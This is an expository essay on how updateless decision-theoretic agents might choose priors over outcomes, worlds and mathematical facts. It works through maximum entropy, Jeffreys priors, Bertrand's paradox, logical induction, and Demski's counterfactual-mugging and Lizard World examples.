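The maximum entropy rule needs a space of outcomes and some constraints, which are facts stated as conditions on the probabilities. You choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that satisfy the constraints. Suppose a machine prints 1, 2 or 3, and you know only that you should expect an average of 2.5. The rule gives the three numbers probabilities of about 11.6, 26.8 and 61.6 per cent. Without the constraint, it gives each number 1/3. An agent that has observed nothing has no such facts, so for a finite list of cases the rule reduces to indifference.

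When there are infinitely many outcomes, the rule also needs a starting measure that defines what counts as evenly spread. *Maximum Probability Theorem* (2019) likens choosing this measure to choosing a prior, and reports an objection by the statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman that the method is therefore circular.

An example in *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008) shows how much the measure matters. Suppose you know that the average of some count is 1. If the starting measure weights all whole numbers equally, maximum entropy gives 0, 1, 2 and so on the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If it gives each number x a weight of 1/x!, the result is a Poisson distribution, which statisticians often use for counts of rare events. The probability of a count of five or more is 3.1 per cent under the first distribution and 0.37 per cent under the second. If Omega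 offers his usual terms, with a count of five or more in place of heads, the threshold of 1/101 falls between these probabilities, so an agent using the first distribution pays and one using the second refuses.

### Jeffreys priors and reference priors

Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule for choosing priors that would not depend on how we express an unknown quantity. His rule needs a statistical model, which says how probable each possible set of data is for each value θ of the unknown. We use the model to calculate the Fisher information I(θ), a measure of how well the data would distinguish θ from values close to it. The prior density is proportional to √I(θ). If we describe the unknown by θ² or log θ instead, the formula gives the same probabilities.

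Take a coin with an unknown chance θ of landing heads, and suppose we toss it a fixed number of times. The Jeffreys prior has the density

1 / (π√(θ(1 − θ))),

which gives a probability of about 6.4 per cent to θ being below 0.01. A uniform prior gives 1 per cent. But if we plan to toss the coin until it first lands heads, the model changes, and the density becomes proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). The prior for the coin's bias now depends on when the experimenter intends to stop.

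Reference priors, which the statistician José Bernardo introduced in 1979, also need a model. They maximise how much one expects to learn about the unknown from repeating the experiment indefinitely. For well-behaved models with one unknown, they agree with Jeffreys's rule. They are meant to let the data dominate the conclusion, which is a good aim for an agent that will update.

### The cube factory

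A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and you know nothing else about it. What is the probability that a cube has a side under half a foot? If you spread your probability evenly over side lengths, the answer is 1/2. But you could also describe the cubes by volume, which lies between 0 and 1 cubic foot. A cube with a side of half a foot has a volume of 1/8 cubic foot, so spreading your probability evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

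The example comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Schwarz uses it in *Simplicity and indifference* to illustrate how hard it is to say which possibilities are similar enough to deserve equal weight. Jeffreys's rule doesn't remove the difficulty, because the prior it gives depends on how the cubes are measured. The rule gives a uniform prior over sides if an inspector measures them with a ruler whose typical error is the same for all cubes, but a uniform prior over volumes if she weighs solid cubes on scales whose typical error is the same for all weights.

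Now suppose the factory makes a single cube and closes. Omega measures it. If the side is half a foot or longer, he asks you for $100. If it is shorter, he gives you $300, provided he predicts that you would have paid had it been longer.

| Agent's prior | Probability of a short side | Value of paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform over side length | 1/2 | 1/2 × 300 − 1/2 × 100 = $100 |
| Uniform over volume | 1/8 | 1/8 × 300 − 7/8 × 100 = −$50 |

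The side turns out to be 0.8 feet. An updateless agent with the first prior pays, and one with the second refuses. As with the agents who disagreed about the coin, no measurement of the cube, however precise, will make them agree.

If the factory had made other cubes earlier, their measurements could help. The agents would see those measurements whether Omega's cube was short or long, so a good policy could respond to them. But what a thousand earlier cubes imply about the next one depends on a prior over how the factory works, and people can spread that prior evenly in different ways too.

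### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

Jaynes agreed that intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally likely. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he proposed being indifferent between problems rather than between events. If two problems differ only in ways that the problem statement leaves open, someone facing either one has the same information and should assign the same probabilities in both.

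Jaynes applied this to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. How probable is it that a randomly drawn chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/2 if you spread probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, 1/3 if you spread it over the angle at which the chord meets the circle, and 1/4 if you spread it over the position of the chord's midpoint. Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto the circle. Since the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's exact size or position, he argued, the answer must stay the same if we shrink the circle or move it slightly. Only 1/2 passes this test. He and a colleague then tossed broom straws at a circle on the floor, and the results of 128 successful throws closely fitted his prediction.

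Weisberg applies the same idea to a factory whose cubes have sides between 1 and 3 inches. With the density 1/x, the probability of a side between 2 and 3 inches is log(3/2)/log 3, or about 0.37, whether x is the side or the volume. This is an improvement on bare indifference, which gives 1/2 for sides and 19/26 for volumes.

The 1/x prior doesn't work for cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, because it gives the short ones infinite total weight. Statisticians call such a prior improper. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that improper priors can still be useful if the probabilities are finite after updating on the data. An updateless agent doesn't update on the data, so it would still give infinite weight to the short cubes and finite weight to the long ones. It would therefore agree to pay $100 if the cube is long in exchange for one cent if it is short.

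Symmetry requirements can also be too strong for any prior to satisfy. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and you want the probability that at least half is wine. Weisberg shows that a density proportional to 1/x gives 1/2 when applied to the ratio of wine to water, or of water to wine, but about 0.27 when applied to the share of wine in the whole. No density gives the same answer for all three. Jaynes himself thought that such problems might be so underspecified that no solution could respect every symmetry. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter of his posthumous textbook, describes the task of turning information into a unique prior as the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

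Even the circle may have no unique answer. In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Drory (2015) derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the symmetries Jaynes used. This is possible because what it means to move or shrink the circle depends on how someone selects the chord. Drory also balanced a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords, or about 1/3, were longer than the triangle's side.

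Jaynes's method therefore needs a selection procedure, and nobody knows of one for a prior over worlds. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, thinks the only other kind of solution is to say that Bertrand conflated several problems, each with its own answer. That doesn't help an agent that has one cube and must choose one policy.

### Williamson's use of evidence

The philosopher Jon Williamson gives evidence a larger role. On his view, as Weisberg presents it, your evidence rules out some probability assignments, and you adopt the remaining one with the highest entropy. For example, if you knew that the factory sets a blade at random along a one-foot ruler, you would have a reason to spread your probability over side lengths.

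Williamson also counts knowledge implicit in our language. We use the same word, "heads", for the tenth toss as for the first nine, and he takes this as evidence that the tosses are related, which rules out equal weights for all 1,024 sequences. But the resulting prior overcorrects, because after one toss lands heads, you become certain that the next will too.

Weisberg's deeper objection uses the word "grue", invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so a language that relies on "grue" would lead us to expect blue ones after that date. Our own language now contains both words, so it can't be our reason for expecting green ones.

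For an updateless agent, the main difficulty is deciding which evidence to use. Williamson's rule takes the evidence as given, so it presupposes an answer to Demski's question of which beliefs belong in the prior and which are observations. With no evidence, the rule defaults to indifference. The choice of evidence can matter even for agents that update. *Maximum Probability Theorem* points out that choosing a maximum-entropy prior and then updating on data may give different results from using similar data to choose the prior.

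### Pettigrew and epistemic risk

Pettigrew's argument in the blog post *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020) begins with a "superbaby", who has to choose a prior with no probabilities to go on. The superbaby can't maximise expected accuracy, because that calculation needs probabilities. So Pettigrew uses a rule for decisions under complete uncertainty. It ranks a prior's possible accuracy scores from best to worst, multiplies each by a weight for its place in the ranking, and adds up the results. Cautious people put more weight on the worst scores, and bold people put more on the best. Pettigrew follows William James in thinking that both attitudes can be rational, because believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims.

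For Omega's coin, let λ be the weight on the better score, and let x be the probability of whichever side the agent thinks at least as likely as the other. With squared error, the agent minimises

λ(1 − x)² + (1 − λ)x².

If λ is 1/2 or less, the best choice is x = 1/2, so a cautious agent pays. If λ is greater, the best choice is x = λ, but the rule doesn't determine which side gets that probability. A very bold agent with λ = 0.995 may give heads a probability of either 99.5 per cent or 0.5 per cent, and whether it pays depends on which of these priors it adopts.

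The argument suits an updateless agent in one respect, because Pettigrew would use his rule only once, to choose a whole prior at the start. Using it repeatedly can lead to losses. Suppose option A is worth 0 in one world and 8 in another, B is worth 8 in the first and 0 in the second, and C is worth 3 in both. Someone who looks only at the worst case chooses C over A and then C over B, for a total of 6. Choosing A and then B would have given her 8 in either world.

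But the rule excludes very little. Babic (2025) notes in a review of the published book, which has the same title, that every prior is permissible under some attitude to risk. Pettigrew accepts this because his aim is to defend permissivism. In 2016 he argued for giving equal weight to each possibility in the finest division that a person's concepts allow, but he has since rejected that argument.

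Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, objects to treating all worlds alike. He thinks a rational agent should give less weight to sceptical scenarios even before it has evidence against them. In his example, you are stranded on an island and the first 17 birds you see are green. With a uniform prior, which the rule requires of cautious people, you have no more reason to expect another green bird than a blue one. The rule allows bold people a more sensible prior, but it also allows them one that makes a blue bird likely. Babic reports Pettigrew's reply that some permissible priors are poor for learning but nobody has to adopt them. However, the rule does require the cautious person to adopt the uniform prior, unless we count her attitude to risk as a choice.

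Caution about the accuracy of its weights leads an agent to pay Omega. If the agent applied the same caution directly to policies, it would refuse, because the worst case is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Pettigrew's argument is about beliefs, and it doesn't explain why an updateless agent should be cautious about accuracy instead of money.

### From factories to whole worlds

Indifference works best where we have background knowledge. In Jaynes's example of poker, we give every arrangement of the deck the same probability and will risk money on that assumption. He supports this by pointing out that an ordinary person lacks the skill to shuffle in a way that consistently preserves some feature of the original order. But a prior over whole worlds includes worlds where people shuffle differently, so we can't use how people shuffle to justify its weights.

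Weisberg adds that there are more ways a universe could be than there are real numbers, and he knows of no version of the principle of indifference that covers so many. If the list of worlds is finite, maximum entropy without constraints weights them equally. So does a reference prior, if enough observations would tell the worlds apart. Jeffreys's formula doesn't apply, because a complete world settles every observation, which leaves no randomness for the Fisher information to measure.

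Jaynes's requirement that the same information should lead to the same probabilities is a justification that doesn't presuppose a prior, and it explains why indifference is attractive. Pettigrew also offers a justification, based on axioms about choice, though Schwarz rejects some of them. Williamson can justify respecting the evidence, but his reason doesn't apply to an agent with none. Maximum entropy can be said to add no information beyond the constraints, but only relative to a list or starting measure that needs its own justification. There are good reasons to use Jeffreys priors and reference priors in statistics, where a model is available and people will update on the data. For an updateless agent choosing weights for whole worlds, they provide a procedure but no reason to follow it.

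Jaynes's requirement gives some support to the usual prior for Omega's coin. Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" before anyone mentions money leaves the problem unchanged, so each side should get probability one half. But swapping "pay" and "refuse" more or less turns Omega into No-mega. An agent that also treats this swap as a symmetry will give the two beings equal weight and refuse to pay.

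## Priors over mathematical facts

The millionth decimal digit of pi is 1, but to someone who has never calculated it, "even" and "odd" seem as interchangeable as "heads" and "tails", so they give each a probability of one half.

### A mugging on a digit of pi

Suppose Omega plays his usual game using this digit, with "even" in place of heads and "odd" in place of tails. If the prior gives "even" a probability of one half, paying is worth $4,950, as it was for the coin. A prior that assigns probability 1 to every consequence of arithmetic gives "even" a probability of 0, so paying is worth −$100.

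The case for paying is also the same as for the coin. Before working out the digit, you would want your later self to pay. But a fast enough machine can compute the digit as easily as 2 + 2, and few people would give up $100 for the sake of a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

Standard decision theory does not allow for this kind of ignorance. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent can carry out every computation relevant to its decision. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace the difficulty to the rule of probability that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. It is a theorem that the digit is odd, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent agent must be at least as sure that the digit is odd as it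 is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Several philosophers have proposed suspending the rule until someone has proved the implication. That permits ignorance, but it doesn't determine what probability an agent should give the digit before the proof, or which facts the agent may be ignorant of. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to find out whether a long row of 1s has an even sum. If Omega staked his money on whether that sum was even, an agent using its prior from before the count might pay, while one using its prior from after the count would refuse.

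UDT also needs mathematical ignorance to work out what each policy would lead to. If the agent is a program that will choose policy π, then the claim that it chooses another policy contradicts a mathematical fact about the program, and anyone who knows that fact gives the claim probability 0. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) asks which laws of logic fail when we suppose such a claim is true, and what else changes with them. It says that a satisfactory formal version of UDT requires a better understanding of this.

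### Probabilities on sentences

In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out what it means for probabilities on the sentences of a formal language to be coherent. Besides following the usual rules of probability, a coherent prior assigns probability 1 to provable sentences and 0 to refutable ones. Such a prior is equivalent to a probability distribution over the consistent completions of a set of axioms, each of which settles every question the axioms leave open. Every completion of Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, contains all of PA's theorems, including the one that gives the millionth digit. A coherent prior over these completions can therefore assign intermediate probabilities to sentences that PA can't settle, but it must assign probability 1 to the correct digit.

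Gaifman also thought that as reasoners see more and more instances of a claim about all numbers, their probability for the claim should approach 1. Marcus Hutter and colleagues endorsed this condition and in 2013 defined a prior on sentences with many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Demski showed that no computer can approximate this prior. More generally, according to Garrabrant and colleagues, no prior that a computer can approximate satisfies Gaifman's condition while also avoiding certainty about unproved claims and meeting even a weak form of coherence.

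In 2012, Demski proposed a prior that samples theories at random. A computer can approximate this prior, which becomes coherent in the limit. *The Two Update Problem Part 3* describes a related prior that samples a Turing machine and treats the sentences the machine prints as a theory. One machine prints everything that follows from the rules of logic, and others add axioms, so PA is among the hypotheses.

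Before it is conditioned on PA's axioms, a prior of this kind can be uncertain about the millionth digit, but it can be just as uncertain about whether 2 + 2 = 4. Once it is fully conditioned on the axioms, both are certain. The ideal prior therefore never assigns probability 1 to the axioms while remaining uncertain about the digit.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein listed conditions that a prior over mathematics should meet, and they ran into a related problem. Soares regarded the conditions as a test of which ideas were worth pursuing. He imagined someone who has one particular model of PA in mind (a mathematical structure in which PA's axioms are true) but cannot compute which one. The millionth digit of pi is odd in every model of PA, so all the priors this person might consider agree about it. A reader objected that one should test the whole algorithm that revises the probabilities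 as it computes, not the prior alone, and Soares agreed. The objection matters even more for an updateless agent, because only the algorithm's unfinished stages leave the digit uncertain.

### Feeding theorems to the universal prior

Another approach reuses the universal prior, which needs only a string of 0s and 1s as input. We can number all the sentences of arithmetic and set the Nth bit to 1 if the Nth sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. A program then searches for proofs, and whenever it proves or refutes a sentence, it conditions the prior on the corresponding bit. The hope is that patterns in these bits will make it possible to predict the others long before the search reaches them.

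But the universal prior's guarantee covers only patterns that a program can generate in full, and no program can list consistent answers to every arithmetical question. Garrabrant and colleagues show that as one adds more of PA's axioms, the weight that the universal prior gives to all of them together shrinks to zero, so the probabilities conditional on them may not be well behaved. The weight must shrink to zero because otherwise a random process could produce a complete extension of PA with positive probability, which is impossible.

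An updateless agent would have a further problem, because it ranks policies by the weights it had before the search revealed anything. At that point the sentences are only numbered bits, and the probability that the digit is even depends on the numbering and the choice of universal machine. The agent also can't work out what its policies would lead to, because it knows no arithmetic yet.

### Logical induction

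Logical induction deals with unfinished reasoning by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) for each sentence φ, and must buy and sell shares at that price. A deductive process gradually publishes theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

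A trader is a strategy that decides what to buy and sell each day based on the prices so far. The strategy for day n must be computable in time polynomial in n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, notes that this limit is not crucial to the definition. Stricter limits give a less sophisticated market that runs faster.

To say when a trader exploits the market, let T_i be its trades on day i and D_n the theorems published by day n. W stands for a way of assigning true or false to every sentence. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

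{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with D_n }

is bounded below but not above. Here, "consistent" means only that W agrees with the published theorems and with the rules for words like "and" and "not". The trader's possible losses are therefore limited, while its possible gains are not. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the theorem, the trader can lose at most what it has paid. After that, it makes 50 cents a day forever, so this market fails the test. A trader can also profit from sentences that have no proof. It might buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the deductive process then publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 together.

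Logical induction relaxes the requirement in the Dutch book argument for coherence. In the original argument, a bookie who knows a logical fact that an agent doesn't can take the agent's money, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses to efficiently computable betting strategies.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. They require the size of every trade to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Without this requirement, a trader could profit at any price for a sentence that means "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". The construction lists all the traders, combines them into a single "supertrader" that includes more of the list each day, and finds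 prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain.

The criterion implies many good properties. The prices converge, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent. Prices also come to reflect patterns faster than the deductive process can verify them. If a program takes an extremely long time to run but always prints 0, 1 or 2, the prices come to imply a high probability that each new input will produce one of these outputs, well before the computation ends. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

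When traders can't find a pattern, prices settle near the frequencies. If remote digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents, and the price of "this digit is even" settles near 50 cents. If the price of "even" stayed at 40 cents, a trader that bought a share for each new digit would make about 10 cents a digit on average. Once traders can compute a digit, they push the prices of these claims about it to $0 or $1.

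This is the kind of ignorance an updateless agent needs. A mature market's prices reflect a great deal of arithmetic, yet the price of "even" is one half when the digit is too hard to compute. The justification for that price does not depend on how anyone lists the possibilities.

### What the criterion leaves open

An updateless agent has to rank its policies by the prices at some particular stage. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about single stages, closure under finite perturbations, which states that if two markets P and P′ have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then P is a logical inductor if and only if P′ is. In their example, an inductor whose beliefs are ruined on the 23rd day, for instance by setting every price to 0, is still a logical inductor.

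This is roughly because exploitation requires unlimited gains, and a trader can gain only a limited amount from finitely many bad days. A reasoner who updates can tolerate those days. Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor may occasionally jump to unwarranted conclusions but always corrects them.

An updateless agent that has frozen its beliefs never makes the correction. By the theorem, for any stage n and any computable assignment of prices between 0 and 1, some logical inductor has exactly those prices at stage n. So the criterion doesn't constrain the prices at the stage when an updateless agent freezes its beliefs. An agent could freeze its beliefs when its inductor gives "2 + 2 = 5" a price of 0.99. Two other agents could freeze their beliefs at the same stage, using inductors that agree at every stage except that one, where one gives "even" a price of 0.5 and the other 0.005.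 The first agent would pay Omega and the second would refuse.

An agent could avoid deliberately ruined inductors by using the algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, which fixes the price at every stage. But the algorithm's early prices depend on its list of traders, and that list is as hard to justify as the choice of a universal machine. Universal priors at least have the invariance theorem, whereas *Universal Inductors* leaves open whether the limiting prices of two inductors that start without any theorems must agree up to a constant factor. Even that much agreement would not settle what the agent should do in the mugging.

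### Choosing a stage

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* makes the choice of stage explicit. The agent first runs a logical inductor to an early stage, f(n), and uses the inductor's prices to choose a policy. The policy determines how the agent acts on the prices at the later stage n. The agent can therefore use everything it has learned by stage n, but only in ways that looked good at stage f(n).

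In the mugging, an agent like this learns to pay when the digit is too hard for the market to compute at stage f(n). It needs an earlier stage to pay on easier digits as well. The table shows how the price of "even" might develop in one inductor. The numbers are invented, except for the price of 0, which the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives to every sentence it has not yet considered.

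| Stage at which the agent chooses its policy | Price of "even" | Price of "odd" | Value of paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the market considers either sentence | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| After the first few trades | 0.002 | 0.998 | −$79.80 |
| After prices settle, with the digit out of reach | 0.5 | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| After a proof of the digit | 0 | 1 | −$100 |

Demski wants the third row. He says that f must be chosen so that the agent's beliefs are already sensible but the critical information has not yet arrived. He admits that he has no principled way to do this and calls the method "just a dirty trick". An agent that pays on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously, which he regards as a real trade-off. His results also concern what happens as n grows without limit. They would still hold if a few stages went wrong, so they guarantee nothing about any single mugging.

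A reader asked why the agent could not use an even earlier stage to decide how to use stage f(n), and then use stage f(n) to decide how to use stage n. Martín Soto later worked with Demski on a report about updateless decisions with logical inductors, in which they tried adding levels of delegation. According to a comment, apparently by Soto, on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, extra levels give more protection against updating on harmful information but also let a very early and ignorant market make more silly decisions. How fast f should grow is still an open question.

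The comment then argues that the problem has no general solution. A market has updated on too little if it is too early and on too much if it is too late, and finding the right point requires already knowing which information you want to update on. You could know this only by thinking about it for a long time, and so updating on everything, or by being lucky enough to start with the right prior. The comment concludes that we should study humans' actual priors and our actual environment instead of looking for a general theorem.

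That argument makes a convincing case that no rule works for every possible agent and environment. It is a less convincing reason to give up on theory, because a rule could exclude the first two rows of the table without being right everywhere. Demski himself said he would be surprised if there were a principled way to find the right stage, but also if there were nothing formal to say about it.

### Changing one digit

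All this assumes that "the digit is even" describes a branch in which an agent might gain something. *Doubts about Updatelessness* challenges this assumption by asking what a universal inductor would do. Such an inductor starts without any theorems and learns about a theory when conditioned on the theory's axioms. In the example, Omega asks for $1 if a remote binary digit is 0, and gives $2 if the digit is 1 and the agent would have paid if it had been 0. The agent has seen enough of the earlier digits to be nearly certain of the remote one.

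If the digit is really 1, the agent adopts the policy of paying and collects $2. This policy costs it almost nothing, because it expects to face the request only in Omega's imagination. If the digit is really 0, it refuses and loses nothing. This is better than always paying, and the agent can do it because it knows enough to recognise when it is inside a false supposition.

Omega could prevent this by altering the agent's calculations so that they also give the wrong digit in the supposed world. But an inductor's traders may compute the digit in many ways, including encrypted methods, random sampling, and undiscovered algorithms. To make the supposition consistent, Omega would have to keep changing more mathematics until he had changed all of it. If he changes only the obvious calculations, the result depends on how the agent thinks.

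Two inductors might both know that the digit is 1. In the first, most of the wealth belongs to traders whose methods are too obscure for Omega to alter. When Omega supposes that the digit is 0, this inductor still believes it is 1 and would pay, so it gets the reward. The second relies on ordinary methods, and Omega's change convinces it that the digit is 0. It would refuse to pay, so it gets nothing. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair because Omega rewards how the agent calculates, not what it does.

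This objection is serious when the agent can compute the digit before it has to answer. It is weaker when the agent can't, because Omega can tell the agent that the digit is odd and see what it does, without altering anything. The agent can't check the claim, so it is in much the same position as with the coin.

*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* describes a different difficulty. It proposes an agent that chooses a policy while uncertain which theory is true and then learns logical facts. The attempt fails because the mugging requires uncertainty about what a computation will output, which is different from uncertainty about which axioms hold. An agent can be completely sure of PA and still not know the millionth digit.

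*Doubts about Updatelessness* also suggests a rule for which facts to ignore. Suppose Omega will ask for $1 if a bit is 0, and will pay $2 if it is 1 and the agent would have paid. Before choosing a policy, the agent may look at a second bit that matches the first 75 per cent of the time. Both bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the agent always pays, its expected gain is ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = $0.50. If it pays only when the second bit is 1, it expects

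½ × (¾ × 2 − ¼ × 1) = $0.625.

So looking is worthwhile, but only if Omega holds the second bit fixed when he imagines the first bit coming out differently. In general, an agent should first update on everything that the predictor will hold fixed, and then choose a policy for the rest. The "right things" to be ignorant of are then the things the predictor varies. But an agent that doesn't know which predictors it will meet still needs a prior over them. *Doubts about Updatelessness* also notes that its theorem, which uses ordinary probabilities, does not quite apply to logical inductors.

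### Which facts to be updateless about

One response is to treat logical and empirical facts alike. An agent that foresees the mugging wants its later self to pay in either case, so updating on digits creates the same conflict between earlier and later preferences as updating on coins.

Agent Simulates Predictor shows, without relying on impossible worlds, why an agent can gain by not letting its action depend on a fact it could compute. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can therefore work out whether the closed box is full before choosing. An agent that acts on this knowledge takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee that, so it leaves the closed box empty. If the agent instead follows Demski's method and chooses its policy at a stage early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice, it will take only the closed box, and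 the predictor will fill it.

The argument from reflection is harder to make rigorous. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* reports a proof by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport that, under certain assumptions, an agent using an early version of UDT has no strict preference for modifying itself. Two of these assumptions, a coherent prior and logical omniscience, together rule out any uncertainty about the digit. The paper claims to replace omniscience with a condition on a logical inductor. If the result holds up, it would support updatelessness about mathematics more directly.

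Others would be updateless about observations but not about computations. One participant in a discussion with Soto argued that such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and can still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that people commonly meet. The participant thought that muggings based on digits of pi were unlikely to be common, and that an agent that expected one could commit in advance, for instance by building another agent to act for it. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly would pay in a mugging based on a single coin toss, but leaned towards never paying in one based on a digit of pi.

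Soto first objected that no sharp boundary separates the two kinds of information, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that we cannot cleanly separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. The defender replied that one can draw the boundary around the agent. Given a prior over universes and an observation channel, the agent updates on what it calculates internally and is updateless about what comes through the channel. Soto acknowledged that the philosophical problem might not matter in practice.

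The reply makes the boundary between observation and computation precise but not natural. An agent that reads the millionth digit off a calculator's display has made an observation, so it pays Omega $100, but if it runs the same program in its own head, it has done a computation, so it refuses. It is hard to see why the agent's decision should depend on where the program runs.

Soto finds his second objection more worrying. Even if everyone agreed on the boundary, other agents might not give up the advantages of being updateless about logic, and might exploit those who did. He thinks this matters mostly in bargaining, where agents may hurry to commit before they have thought much. He doesn't think advance commitments solve the problem, because the agent has to choose them before it has done the thinking needed to choose them well.

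The defender conceded that the policy would lose some value and was willing to accept the loss. They also asked for a realistic case in which being updateless about logic helps a bargainer, since Soto's examples seemed mainly to show it leading to terrible decisions. This is a fair challenge, though Agent Simulates Predictor shows that being updateless about logic can help when a weaker predictor is involved.

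Kosoy makes a similar distinction for a different reason. She thinks an agent should be Bayesian about physics and stick to its prior there, but should learn about logic. Her standard for the logical part is "no regret", which roughly means that any gap between the agent's average result and what the best available policy would have averaged should shrink to zero over time. She expects this condition to guarantee that the agent eventually learns, but said in 2024 that a formal proof was still future work.

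An agent of this kind might not need a prior over digits. If Omega played the game with a long series of different digits, about half of them even, a policy of paying would earn about $4,950 a round on average, and a policy of refusing would earn nothing. A learner that compared the results of the two policies would have a reason to pay. But if Omega appears only once, with one digit, the agent has no record to learn from, and someone still has to decide whether to group that digit with other remote digits of pi or with facts like 2 + 2 = 4.

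## Whether an agent with a broad prior can still learn

A long record of games against Omega gives a learner a reason to pay only if experience can change what the learner does. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that experience may fail to change what an updateless agent with a broad prior does. If so, UDT can go wrong even in problems where everyone agrees on the answer, because the agent may never act on the fact that it is facing them.

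### Why the prior has to be broad

In a thought experiment, the story supplies the agent's prior. Demski describes a more realistic case, in which the agent has existed for some time, has learned a fair amount about the world, and is confident from its evidence that it now faces a counterfactual mugging. The usual answer also requires that nothing else in the agent's prior affects what it should do there, which Demski finds implausible.

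An agent needs a broad prior to learn. Suppose its prior contains only worlds where red berries are safe. The best policy by that prior is to eat them, even after many stomach aches. If we add worlds where the berries are poisonous, the best policy may be to taste one and stop if it causes a stomach ache. An updateless agent then behaves as if it had learned, although its prior hasn't changed. This works because the payoff in each berry world depends only on what the agent does in that world.

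But a prior broad enough for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, such as Solomonoff's prior, also includes worlds whose payoffs depend on what the agent does in our world.

### Lizard World

Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives it a 50 per cent chance of ending up in Lizard World and not on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake. They give a large reward to anyone whose policy matches what an updating agent would do. (They make an exception for the pursuit of their own reward, which an updating agent on Earth would ignore.)

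The agent is in fact on Earth, where it meets Omega. Let ℓ be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward in dollars. Paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − ℓ) and refusing is worth ℓR. If ℓ is 1/2, the agent refuses when the reward is above $4,950. If ℓ is 1/1000, it refuses when the reward is above about $4.9 million. Nothing the agent observes on Earth changes this calculation.

The problem extends beyond this example, which may look harmless because many people think the agent should refuse Omega anyway. Other lizards could reward other conduct, such as going barefoot on Earth. If their reward is large enough, the agent will go barefoot all its life, however much evidence it has that it will never meet a lizard. Demski worries that UDT with a broad prior will obey "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

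He calls the claim that UDT solves counterfactual mugging "somewhat imaginary". A realistic agent has to learn which problem it faces, and UDT doesn't learn this by default.

### The same coin every week

Demski's essay opens with a different example, in which Omega's coin lands tails and you pay the $100. A week later he returns, says he is using the same toss, and asks for another $100. He will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000 for every week in which he predicted that you would pay after tails.

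The prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so each week's payment is worth $4,950. Demski assumes that later weeks count for less, which keeps the total finite. If each week counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, a policy of always paying is worth $495,000. Paying in only some weeks is worth less, so an updateless agent pays every time.

Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have handed over $10,000 for a branch that never happened. He expects them to feel even more uneasy if Omega uses a digit of pi. Dai replied that he was happy with how UDT handles the repeated game. Another reader saw no difference between the repeated game and a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment.

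Demski accepted that the repeated mugging persuades only people who already share the intuition, and came to think that Lizard World makes the point better. In the repeated mugging, the agent pays because it gives heads a weight of one half, which most people consider correct, so the case is an objection to UDT itself. In Lizard World, the agent acts on a weight that hardly anyone would defend, so the objection is to combining UDT with a broad prior.

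### Would a reasonable prior be enough?

Dai asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve the problem automatically by giving such worlds little weight. He compared the lizards with the God who rewards people for avoiding apples.

Demski answered that an updating agent is better protected, because people can also correct its estimates of what its actions are worth. Such corrections don't change an updateless agent's prior weights. A preference for simple hypotheses may still help, but Demski doubts it helps much. If the lizards reward conduct in many worlds, their program doesn't need extra code to pick out Earth, so it may be short.

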